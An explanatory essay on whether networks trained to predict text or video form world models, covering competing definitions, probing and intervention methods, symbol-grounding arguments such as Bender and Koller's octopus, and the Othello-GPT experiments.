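# World models in networks trained to predict text and in networks trained to predict video

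## What would it mean for a text or video predictor to have a world model?

A world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain, and of how that state changes, which a system uses to make its predictions. Psychologists and control engineers had the idea long before anyone trained a large neural network. Researchers now disagree about whether world models form in language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, and in video models, which learn to predict frames. Some think that these networks come to represent the things the texts and videos are about. Others think that they rely on surface statistics, meaning regularities among the inputs themselves, such as which words or patterns of pixels tend to follow others.

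When a hand lets go of a cup near the edge of a table, the cup falls if its centre of mass is beyond the edge, and a few millimetres can make the difference. A text predictor receives a description such as "She set the cup down with most of its base over the edge and let go. It" and outputs probabilities for the next word. A good predictor gives "fell" a much higher probability than "stayed". A video predictor receives an image or a short clip and outputs further frames, in which the cup either falls or stays still.

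The sentence gives the decisive measurement in words ("most of its base"), while the picture shows the overhang only as geometry. The video predictor must also draw the result. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built on cases of this kind, describes working out the outcome and rendering it as entangled jobs for video models. Both kinds of predictor could also get the right answer from regularities in their training data, without representing where the cup stands. In stories, "edge" and "let go" tend to come shortly before "fell". In clips, a cup that starts near an edge is probably there because somebody filmed an accident.

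### What the training rewards

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes for each position a probability for every possible next token. The product of these gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the tokens that really came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token was "fell", the penalty is 0.51 for a network that gave it a probability of 0.6 and 2.30 for one that gave it 0.1. The penalty has no term for cups or tables. But the training text is full of events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, suggests that a network may come to represent these implicitly in the course of predicting the text. Zhu also warns that plausible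 continuations do not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons.

Training on video comes in three main forms. The first works like language-model training. The network predicts the next frame, or the next patch of a frame, from those before it, and training raises log p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ), where o stands for an observation. Some early versions output a single frame and were trained to minimize its pixel error. If a cup might fall or might stay, and the error is squared, the single frame with the lowest expected error is the average of the two outcomes, which shows a half-transparent cup in both places. Probabilistic versions avoid this by allowing several distinct futures.

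In diffusion, the method behind most current video generators, an encoder compresses a clip into a smaller array of numbers, the training procedure adds random noise to that array, and the network learns to remove it. To generate a clip, the system starts from pure noise, removes it over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt or a first frame, and decodes the result into pixels. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these generators have no separate variable for the state of the scene and use the record of past frames instead. Even without such a variable in the architecture, the network's internal numbers may still come to represent the state. In many of these models, every frame in the clip can also influence every other, so later frames help shape earlier ones, which is odd for a model meant to run from cause to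 effect.

The third form, latent prediction, predicts learned summaries of the video instead of pixels. An encoder turns each observation into a summary, a vector z, and a second network predicts the summary of the missing or future part of the video. Meta's V-JEPA models work this way. The encoder can collapse, which means it outputs the same constant for every frame. The summaries are then perfectly predictable but carry no information about the video. Designers add constraints to prevent this. LeWorldModel, one of the systems that Zhu covers, pushes the summaries towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution so that different inputs keep different summaries.

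All three can learn from ordinary footage, without a record of the actions that led to the next frame. Zhu distinguishes these passive predictors from action-conditioned ones, which learn p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next observation given the history h and the action a. A passive predictor shown a hand beside the cup averages over what hands in its training clips did next. An action-conditioned predictor can take either a push or no push as input, and should predict a different outcome for each.

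### Competing definitions

The classic account comes from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) broke prediction into three steps: translating an external process into symbols, deriving further symbols from those, and translating the result back into events. An organism that has in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives before committing to one. For Craik, a model shares the "relation-structure" of the thing it imitates, so that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time, but it need not look like that thing. His example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations to give the height of the water.

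Photographic realism by itself is therefore not evidence that a video generator has a world model, and a text predictor could have one without containing anything like a picture. Craik also expected every working model to break down somewhere, because a model is different from the thing it represents. So a wrong answer about one cup shows where a network's model breaks down, if it has one, but does not by itself show that it has none.

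In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, a world model is a component that stands in for the environment, and the test is whether an agent can plan or practise in it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a three-part system for a car-racing game. One network compressed each frame to 32 numbers, z. A second learned P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), the distribution of the next compressed frame given the action, the current compressed frame and the network's own memory, h. A controller with only 867 parameters chose the actions. Both networks learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, without any information about the score. When the controller received only z, it averaged 632 points and wobbled on sharp corners. When it also received h, it averaged 906, above the 900 at which the game counts as solved. In a second game, where the player dodges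 fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned simulator, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look inside the network instead. Start with a scene s. Some process α, a camera or a person writing, turns the scene into data. The network's computation splits at some layer into a first part f₁, from data to internal activations, and a second part f₂, from activations to output. The network contains a world model if a simple function g of the activations recovers a simple description φ of the scene:

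g(f₁(α(s))) = φ(s)

For the cup, φ(s) could be how many centimetres its centre lies past the edge. In practice the equation holds only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept that a network may use a partial model alongside rules of thumb.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, so they add conditions. The model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function of the raw data yields the same description. Tables of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear picture of social relations and geography, so finding a linear map of the world inside a language model does not by itself show that the network's own computation produced it. The model must also be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function of the output yields it either, since a network trained to report sentiment will of course represent sentiment. Finally, to matter, the model must be *causal*,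 meaning that some aspect of the output depends on it.

The first two conditions apply differently to text and video. If a video shows one cup against a plain background from a fixed camera, a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses gives the cup's position in both the input and output frames. A video network that represents a visible object's position may therefore only be passing on information from its input. Whether the cup is about to fall is a better test, because no single pixel pattern in the first frame reveals it. For a text network, even the position can be a good test if the text implies it without stating it.

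On this account, a network can produce correct outputs without having a world model. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe correctly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but contains no model of the game. They also note that the networks Ha and Schmidhuber called world models need not contain one in this sense. Their own criteria are incomplete, because they leave the effects of actions to later work. *Beyond World Models* (2025) defines a world model more fully, as representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. This definition is closer to what most people in the dispute seem to have in mind.

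Other writers define world models differently. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes next-scene video prediction the core task of a world model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, counts a system that generates plausible future video as a world model only if its predictions serve control, planning or a similar use. In *OpenWorldLib*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) require representations built from perception, simulation conditioned on actions, and long-term memory. They explicitly exclude text-to-video generation, arguing that it lacks complex perceptual input, although they grant that producing video shows some understanding of physics. They also exclude code generation and web search.

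So whether a system counts as having a world model depends on whose definition one uses. In the table, the exclusion of text-to-video generators comes from Zeng and colleagues themselves, and the other entries come from applying each definition as worded.

| Definition | Text-to-video generator | Language model trained only on text |
|---|---|---|
| Craik: shares the relation-structure of what it imitates | Depends on how it works inside | Depends on how it works inside |
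| Ha and Schmidhuber: predicts the next state given an action, well enough to train an agent | Fails unless it accepts actions | Possible where the text supplies actions and results |
| *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*: next-scene video prediction | Passes, at least in part | Fails |
| Zeng and colleagues: perception, action-conditioned simulation, memory | Fails | Fails |
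| Li and colleagues: simple, non-trivial readout of the state from inside | Depends on what probes find | Depends on what probes find |

Several of these judgments depend only on the type of input or output, so they can be made without examining a network. That may be sensible for someone choosing a component for a robot, but it cannot establish what a predictor has learned. For that question, the criteria of Li and colleagues are the most useful of the set, because experiments can show that a network fails them.

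### Reading a network and changing it

The main instrument is the probe, a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from another network's activations. In the linear case

estimate = Wh + b

where h is the vector of activations at some layer and W and b are numbers that the researcher fits on examples with known answers. Suppose a layer has three activations (real ones have thousands) and the quantity is the distance in centimetres of the cup's centre past the edge. Let fitting give W = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and b = 0.2. A new scene produces h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The estimate is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.7, so the cup should fall. Another scene produces h = (0.4, 1.0, 1.2) and an estimate of −1.1, which puts the centre safely over the table. If such estimates match the true distances on scenes that played no part in the fitting, the information is present in the layer in a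 form that a weighted sum can extract.

With enough parameters and examples, a probe can learn the task itself, using the activations merely to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect by probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second probe's result is weaker evidence that the activations encode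 parts of speech, because that probe could memorise nearly all the random tags.

The correction can also change which layer looks most informative. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is just easier to pick up from the first layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to giving each word a fixed random tag. It argues that this makes the task unlike language, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and that the best solution to such a task is pure memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a high probe score, and treats low selectivity as a sign that the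 probe may have exploited spurious features.

Even a selective probe shows only that a researcher can read the overhang from the activations. The network's later layers may ignore it. Li and colleagues describe the simplest such case, in which half of a layer carries a perfect model of the world and the later layers use only the other half. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something like this in practice by splitting activations into separate features and deleting some of them. Deleting features that the probe and the network both relied on flipped the network's output much more often than deleting an equal number that only the probe used.

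Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activations in the middle of a run and watching the output. In the example, the smallest change to h that moves the probe's reading from 1.7 to −1.1 shifts it from (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) to about (1.35, −1.22, 1.36). The input stays the same, so if the text predictor's probability now moves from "fell" to "stayed", or the cup in the video predictor's output now stands still, the later layers depended on something in the direction that was changed. Li and colleagues discuss an early demonstration that used a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Holding that neuron at zero made the network write hostile reviews, and holding it at one made it write favourable ones.

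Interventions are stronger evidence than decoding for this reason, but they can also mislead. A large enough change to the activations can make a network output a word through a computation it never normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines whether the network would naturally compute the altered activation and continue from it, and whether later steps treat the new value as the proposed variable. Researchers can guard against misleading results by copying activations from a real run on another input, a method called activation patching. They can also check more than one consequence. If the edit changed the network's representation so that the cup is back on the table, the text should also not mention broken china two sentences later.

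### Two questions about text-only training

We can use these tools to separate two questions that people often conflate when they judge a language model by the fact that it learned from text. The first is whether we can conclude that a network has no world model because it was trained only on text. The second is whether text outputs alone can establish that it has one.

Answering yes to the first question means making a claim about every network of the kind, present and future. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun takes roughly this position, holding that language models that predict one token after another lack world models in principle. A single good counterexample would refute such a broad claim, and the best-known candidate is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on sequences of moves in a board game. But showing that Othello-GPT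 represents a board would do little to show that another network, such as a chatbot, represents a kitchen.

Under Li and colleagues' definition, correct predictions do not, strictly speaking, show that a network has a world model, because a lookup table could make the same predictions. It is less clear how far that example generalizes. Tic-tac-toe has about a quarter of a million possible games, and a table of them fits on any computer, but no table could hold every short story about a cup. When the inputs are too many to store and differ enough from the training data, a long run of correct answers makes a pure lookup very implausible, although the network could still be using a collection of shallow rules. Failures are also ambiguous, since a network that combines a partial model with rules of thumb will sometimes follow the wrong one.

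Likewise, training a network on video does not guarantee that it models what the video shows, and a convincing clip does not establish that it does. Wang and colleagues give the example of a generated clip of a falling apple, where it is unclear whether the network has captured the dynamics of the scene or is following a text prompt that says the apple falls. Luo and colleagues address this with a neutral prompt that names the possible outcomes without hinting at the rule, and they compare two nearly identical first frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. This is still evidence from outputs, but a network that reproduces a memorised clip of a falling cup can get only one of the two right.

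Many leading systems cannot help answer the first question, because they did not learn from text alone. The Gemini models that Luo and colleagues used as judges take video as input, so their answers about a cup may depend partly on pictures of cups they have processed. Text-only training has lasted longer among openly released models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025. Text-to-video generators have a similar problem, because they learn from captioned clips, and the captions contain people's descriptions of what happened. The cleanest evidence about text therefore comes from smaller networks built for the purpose, where researchers know every symbol the network received and can compute the true state behind it.

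## Does training on text alone rule out a model of the world?

The best-known arguments against text-only training are about meaning. They conclude that the words a text-only network processes are not about anything, or that the network cannot learn what they are about. Neither conclusion settles whether the network has a world model in the sense of Li and colleagues. A network could meet their criteria while philosophers still disputed whether its activations are about a cup. But if text lacked the information needed to reconstruct a scene, that would also rule out a world model, so each argument's assumptions matter.

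### The dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The entry for "zebra" gives the characters for "horse" and "stripes". Looking up "horse" leads to more characters, and so on round the book. Adding the whole of Chinese literature would not help, Harnad thought, because it is just more symbols. The argument runs:

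1. A purely symbolic system has only symbols, and rules for manipulating them by their shape.
2. These rules, and the relations between the symbols, do not determine what any symbol is about.
3. So the symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

The system lacks grounding, meaning whatever connects a symbol or an internal representation to the thing it is about. Harnad proposed starting with the senses. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight can attach the names to what they see. "Zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, then inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and this person could identify a zebra the first time they saw one.

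Harnad did not aim the argument at neural networks, which he held are not symbol systems in the strict sense. He thought them good candidates for connecting names to sensory patterns, although a language model receives none. He also presented grounding as a problem for theories of the human mind, and he saw no reason to demand that symbols mean anything to a machine if they alone produced all the performance an engineer wanted. So the argument does not imply that a text-only system will get the falling cup wrong. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) nonetheless applies it to text in general, on the grounds that words are ungrounded symbols too.

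The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that a being without senses could still think, so the lack of senses does not by itself show that a language model cannot think or understand. His argument gives no reason to believe that language models do think. It is also easier to imagine a being without senses thinking about numbers than about cups.

### The octopus

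Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), turned the worry into an argument about language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and a communicative intent i, which is what a speaker uses the expression to convey. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.

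In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus passes for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often sent that. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what the words refer to and has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, returned "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on it.

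The argument behind the story is:

1. Text gives a learner only form, the observable marks of a language.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone contains too little information to work out that relation.
4. So no amount of text can teach the learner meaning.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus's use of language to diverge eventually from that of a competent speaker, but this prediction has held up poorly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) already noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They imagine an octopus that replies so well that the islanders may never notice the impersonation, and they ask whether its messages would mean anything even then, a question that no message from the octopus could settle.

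Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because people constantly have new things to communicate, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This leaves out the possibility that matters most for world models, which is that the octopus could learn about the world from the messages. If it had worked out that coconuts are heavy, that they roll, and that they hurt when they land on somebody, it could answer new questions about them without having memorised the answers or seen a coconut. Bender and Koller do allow that language models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning, and a partial world model might be one.

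Their programming example shows that their conclusion depends on what counts as form. Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could not learn to execute programs if it never saw one run. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding.

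Next-token prediction may not need a separate mechanism for learning the results of actions, because text already records many of them. When a software test states that the square of 7 should be 49, training rewards the network for predicting "49", even if the training data never explains what a test is. Ordinary prose also records actions and their results, as in "She let go of the cup. It fell."

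### Two ways to resist the octopus

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning depends on conceptual role, or how a concept relates to other concepts, rather than on a link between words and outside things. To know what "cup" means is largely to know that cups hold liquid, that people drink from them, and that many break if they land on stone. A neural network can learn such relations from text. The view assumes that relations between internal states suffice for an important part of meaning, which is very plausible for a word like "and" but less clear for "cup". Coelho Mollo and Millière object that people could invent indefinitely many coherent systems of concepts, and something has to explain why ours fits this world.

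Anders Søgaard argues in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023) that form probably contains enough information to work out what words refer to. People everywhere talk about the same fairly stable world, so which concepts occur together in text reflects how things are related. Suppose we learn from text that three towns lie at distances of 2 (P to Q), 3 (Q to R) and 4 (P to R), and a map shows three unlabelled dots at the same distances. Only one assignment of names to dots fits. If all the distances were equal, all six assignments would fit. Thousands of words with irregular relations between them should leave few such ambiguities. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss experiments in which language models' representations of colour words roughly matched the geometry of colour space.

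All this assumes that text reflects the structure of the world faithfully enough. Bender and Koller doubt that the distribution of words matches the distribution of things. They give the example of dogs' four legs, which people seldom mention because nearly every dog has them. The mathematician Max Newman raised another difficulty in 1928. Given two sets of the same size, one can always define relations on the second that mirror the relations on the first. A match of structure is therefore trivial unless the relations matter independently, as distance does. Li and colleagues' requirement that a readout be simple guards against this.

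### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that structure helps, but think reference also needs the right causes and the right history. They call the problem "vector grounding" because language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, whereas Harnad's systems used symbols. Other writers have used "grounding" to mean ties between words and sensory representations, ties among words, agreement between speakers, or links to a database. All of these connect one representation to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's remedy has the same gap, because linking "horse" to an internal image of a horse doesn't explain why that image is about horses.

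On their account, an internal state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. A neuron that evolution selected for detecting edges misrepresents when it fires and there is no edge. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke was not selected to carry that information. "Function" here has the biological sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, which gives secreting melatonin as the function of the pineal gland.

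A text-trained network gets its information about the world through people. Writers see cups and describe them, and the descriptions shape the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how people can talk about enriched uranium because they learned of it from others, even though hardly anyone has been near it.

They point mainly to fine-tuning with human feedback as the history of selection. People rank a model's answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the raters prefer true answers, training keeps the internal states that help produce them. Suppose one such state tracks how far a cup hangs over the edge of a table. If it takes a high value when the cup is standing safely on the table, it fails to do what it was selected for, and so it misrepresents the cup. One weakness is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so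 training may select states that track the raters' opinions where these differ from the facts.

More tentatively, they think prediction alone may be enough to produce a world model in narrow domains such as board games, where the most efficient way to predict the next move is to track the board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière restated the argument in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog. A reader, Wolfgang Stegemann, replied that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can represent things, and they say explicitly that this does not amount to understanding. Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that any such theory is itself made of language, so it can produce only another concept about grounding, not grounding itself. That is true of the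 theory, but the claim was that training produces the grounding.

### What can be proved about text

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formulate the question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner has access to assertions, pieces of text that give indirect clues about meaning, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. It has to emulate the expressions' meaning, for instance by giving two expressions the same representation exactly when they are equivalent, but it does not have to find out what they refer to.

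The learner can do this if the language is strongly transparent, which means roughly that an expression has the same value wherever it appears. In arithmetic without variables, for example, the learner can represent both "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" as "5", the shortest expression that the assertions equate with them. It then gets every equivalence right without having a concept of number.

Variables make an expression's value depend on context. "x + 1" equals "5" after "x = 4" but not after "x = 9", so two expressions are equivalent only if they agree in every context, and there may be infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues show that emulation can then become uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to achieve it. Natural language has many expressions whose value changes with context, such as "my cup" and "here". *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*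 (2022) tested the idea on language models using an artificial logic language. Removing strong transparency, the property that an expression's value doesn't depend on context, made the models substantially worse at emulating meaning, with everything else unchanged.

The theorem concerns perfect emulation of every language in a class. It does not rule out a learner that gets most equivalences right in the contexts people write about, which is all a world model needs to predict a falling cup.

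William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen reached a more hopeful result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). An ideal model here is one that gives every text exactly the probability with which speakers produce it. In the simplest case, speakers say only true things and choose at random among the true sentences. Write p(xy) for the probability that a speaker says x and then y about the same situation. Then x entails y, so that y is true whenever x is, exactly when

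p(xy) = p(xx)

If a sentence y is true in every situation where a sentence x is true, speakers can truthfully follow x with y as often as they can repeat x. If x is sometimes true without y, they can't truthfully say xy in those situations, though they can still repeat x.

In a simple example, a cup is equally likely to stay on the table, fall and survive, or fall and break. The language has only the sentences "It stayed", "It fell" and "It broke". When the cup breaks, both "It fell" and "It broke" are true, and the speaker picks each half the time. "It broke. It fell." has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. "It broke. It broke." has the same probability, so "It broke" entails "It fell". "It fell. It broke." also has a probability of 1/12, but "It fell. It fell." has a probability of 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, so "It fell" does not entail "It broke".

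Real people avoid telling listeners what they have just told them, so the full version of the theory assumes that speakers weigh how informative a sentence is against the effort of saying it. The test compares how readily speakers add y after x with how readily they repeat y. If x entails y, both additions are equally uninformative. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tried a similar test on real language models. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, probably because people repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumes.

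Neither theorem shows that a model can learn from text what sentences refer to. The probabilities in the cup example would be the same if "It stayed" meant that the day was dry, "It fell" that it rained and "It broke" that the cellar flooded. An ideal model of that tiny language would capture which sentence follows from which, but not whether the sentences were about a cup or the weather. A larger body of text would rule out some interpretations, because cups and rain are related differently to other things, but Søgaard and his critics disagree about whether it would leave only one.

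### Are pixels any better?

*LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave*, a forum post, gives the popular form of the case against text. The post asks readers to imagine waking up with no knowledge of anything and having to continue the sequence 58, 2, 74, 578. It then argues that an elephant is a lot easier to make sense of from a picture. But the picture is easy for a person who already has a working visual system. A video network receives a frame as numbers too, perhaps 0.42, 0.43, 0.11, with no explanation of what they measure. This suggests a symmetry argument:

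1. A text predictor receives numbers that stand for tokens, and a video predictor receives numbers that stand for colour and brightness.
2. Neither receives the things that the numbers came from.
3. So if "it only sees form" rules out a world model in a text predictor, it rules one out in a video predictor as well.

Harnad wrote that the image in a camera has meaning only for whoever interprets it. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reports that several authors extend the grounding problem to representations that are not symbols. Bender and Koller imagine a system given large amounts of English text and many photographs, with nothing linking the two, and argue that it could not answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

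Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does. A network trained on millions of these lifelong recordings to predict the next few seconds would have rich links between words, sights and movements. But it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does.

The best answer to the symmetry argument is about how the numbers arise. When light from a cup passes through a lens, physics fixes where it lands. In a simple camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres away appears at the image position

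u = fX / Z

where f is a constant of the camera. With f = 1,000 pixels and the cup two metres away, moving the cup one centimetre sideways shifts its image by five pixels. Nobody has to notice the movement or think it worth recording. A writer can leave out the centimetre, misjudge it or invent the cup. Text does mirror the world in places, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" gives events in the order in which they happened, but images do so throughout. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a network might therefore get at properties such as shape more directly from images.

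This is a good reason to expect video to carry more information than text about position and movement, and more reliable information. It does not show that a video predictor extracts that information or that text lacks it. A camera also loses information. A cup twice as wide and twice as far away produces the same image, since X and Z both double. A writer can mention that somebody has glued the cup to the table, which the picture may not reveal. People shape footage too, by choosing where to point the camera and when to cut, and animators can make a cup hang in the air indefinitely.

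Some text involves no human judgement when it is written. An automatic weather station prints a temperature every minute, and its digits depend on the air as lawfully as the pixels in a video of a cup depend on the cup. The important difference is therefore between more and less faithful records, and text and video both include some of each. Coelho Mollo and Millière place language models, vision-language models and their imaginary network on a continuum, according to how much information about the world their data contain.

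They are stricter, though, about some networks that learn from images. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, fails their test for reference because they see nothing in its training that selects for tracking the world. This seems inconsistent with what they accept for board games. If tracking the board counts because it is the best way to predict the next move, then tracking dogs should count when it is the best way to match captions to pictures of dogs. The same would apply to a video predictor that tracks a cup in order to predict the next frame. In their 2026 post, they still hold that a model with pixel input needs the right learning history. They point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, where training keeps internal states partly because those states lead to successful actions.

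### Which of these disputes experiments could settle

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Thought requires senses | Philosophical argument about what thought is |
| Conceptual role is enough for meaning | A theory of meaning |
| A text-trained network's states refer to things in the world | First a choice of what reference requires, then evidence about training and internal states |
| Assertions allow perfect emulation of a given class of languages | Mathematical proof |
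| Text about some domain contains enough information to reconstruct its state | Experiments with text from a world whose true state is known |
| A network trained only on text represents that state and uses it | Probes and interventions |
| Video teaches position and movement more efficiently than text | Training comparable networks on matched descriptions and footage |

Experiments can test the claim that text-only training rules out a world model, at least under Li and colleagues' definition. Someone could accept that a network passes every probe and intervention and still insist that it holds only an uninterpreted copy of the world's structure. That objection is about whether the network's internal states refer to anything in the world, and it gives no reason to expect the network to be wrong about an object such as a cup. Anyone who objects because the network receives only uninterpreted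 numbers should object to video predictors for the same reason.

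## What has been found inside networks trained only on symbols?

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on games of Othello recorded only as lists of moves. They then looked inside the model for a representation of the board.

### The Othello experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White starts with D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can then reply with C4, C6 or E6.

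The network received each move as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that there was a board or that C5 is next to D5. The four centre squares are full from the start, so nobody plays on them, and the vocabulary of 60 moves has no symbol for D5. Yet the legal replies to C5 depend on the colour of the disc on D5.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one copy of an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on championship Othello games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top predicted move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time for the first copy, 0.01 per cent for the second and 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. To check that the network was not relying on memorised games, they trained another copy on 20 million games that did not open with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on sequences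 absent from its training data was only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes misclassified at the best layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
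| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network is an important control because even random weights preserve some information about earlier moves. If the probe had been computing the board itself from that information, it should have done about as well on the untrained network as on the trained one. Instead, it got a quarter of the squares wrong with the untrained network.

The next step was to change the board inside the network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations at the latest move, x, in small steps until the probe reported a different state for one square:

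x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also use activations that still encode the old board.

If an edit turned D5 back to white after Black's opening move in the example above, White's legal replies would change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No real game can reach this position, since playing C5 always turns D5 black. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced reachable positions and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for the reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06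 for the unreachable ones.

Even when the altered board showed a position that no legal sequence of moves could reach, the network produced almost exactly the moves that the rules allow there. This result is especially telling because a network that had learned only which replies follow which sequences would have had no sequence to base its moves on.

These results meet the conditions for a world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later set out. The board is not a simple function of either the list of moves or the predicted replies, and the predictions depend on it. Othello-GPT is therefore a counterexample to the claim that next-token predictors cannot have world models. Chatbots have a harder task, because a story about a kitchen leaves out most of the kitchen, while a list of Othello moves contains everything needed to work out the board.

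### Why the linear probes failed

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the linear probes' 20 per cent error rate to the labels. They trained linear probes to classify discs as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours") instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from 75.0 per cent to 99.6 per cent, slightly above the earlier nonlinear probe's 98.7 per cent.

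Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is. The network represents ownership, m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours":

m = c × t, and therefore c = m × t

A probe has to multiply m by t to recover the colour, but a linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights. The weight on m would have to be positive on Black's turns and negative on White's, so no single weight works for a whole game. The probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones, which explains why it did better than chance.

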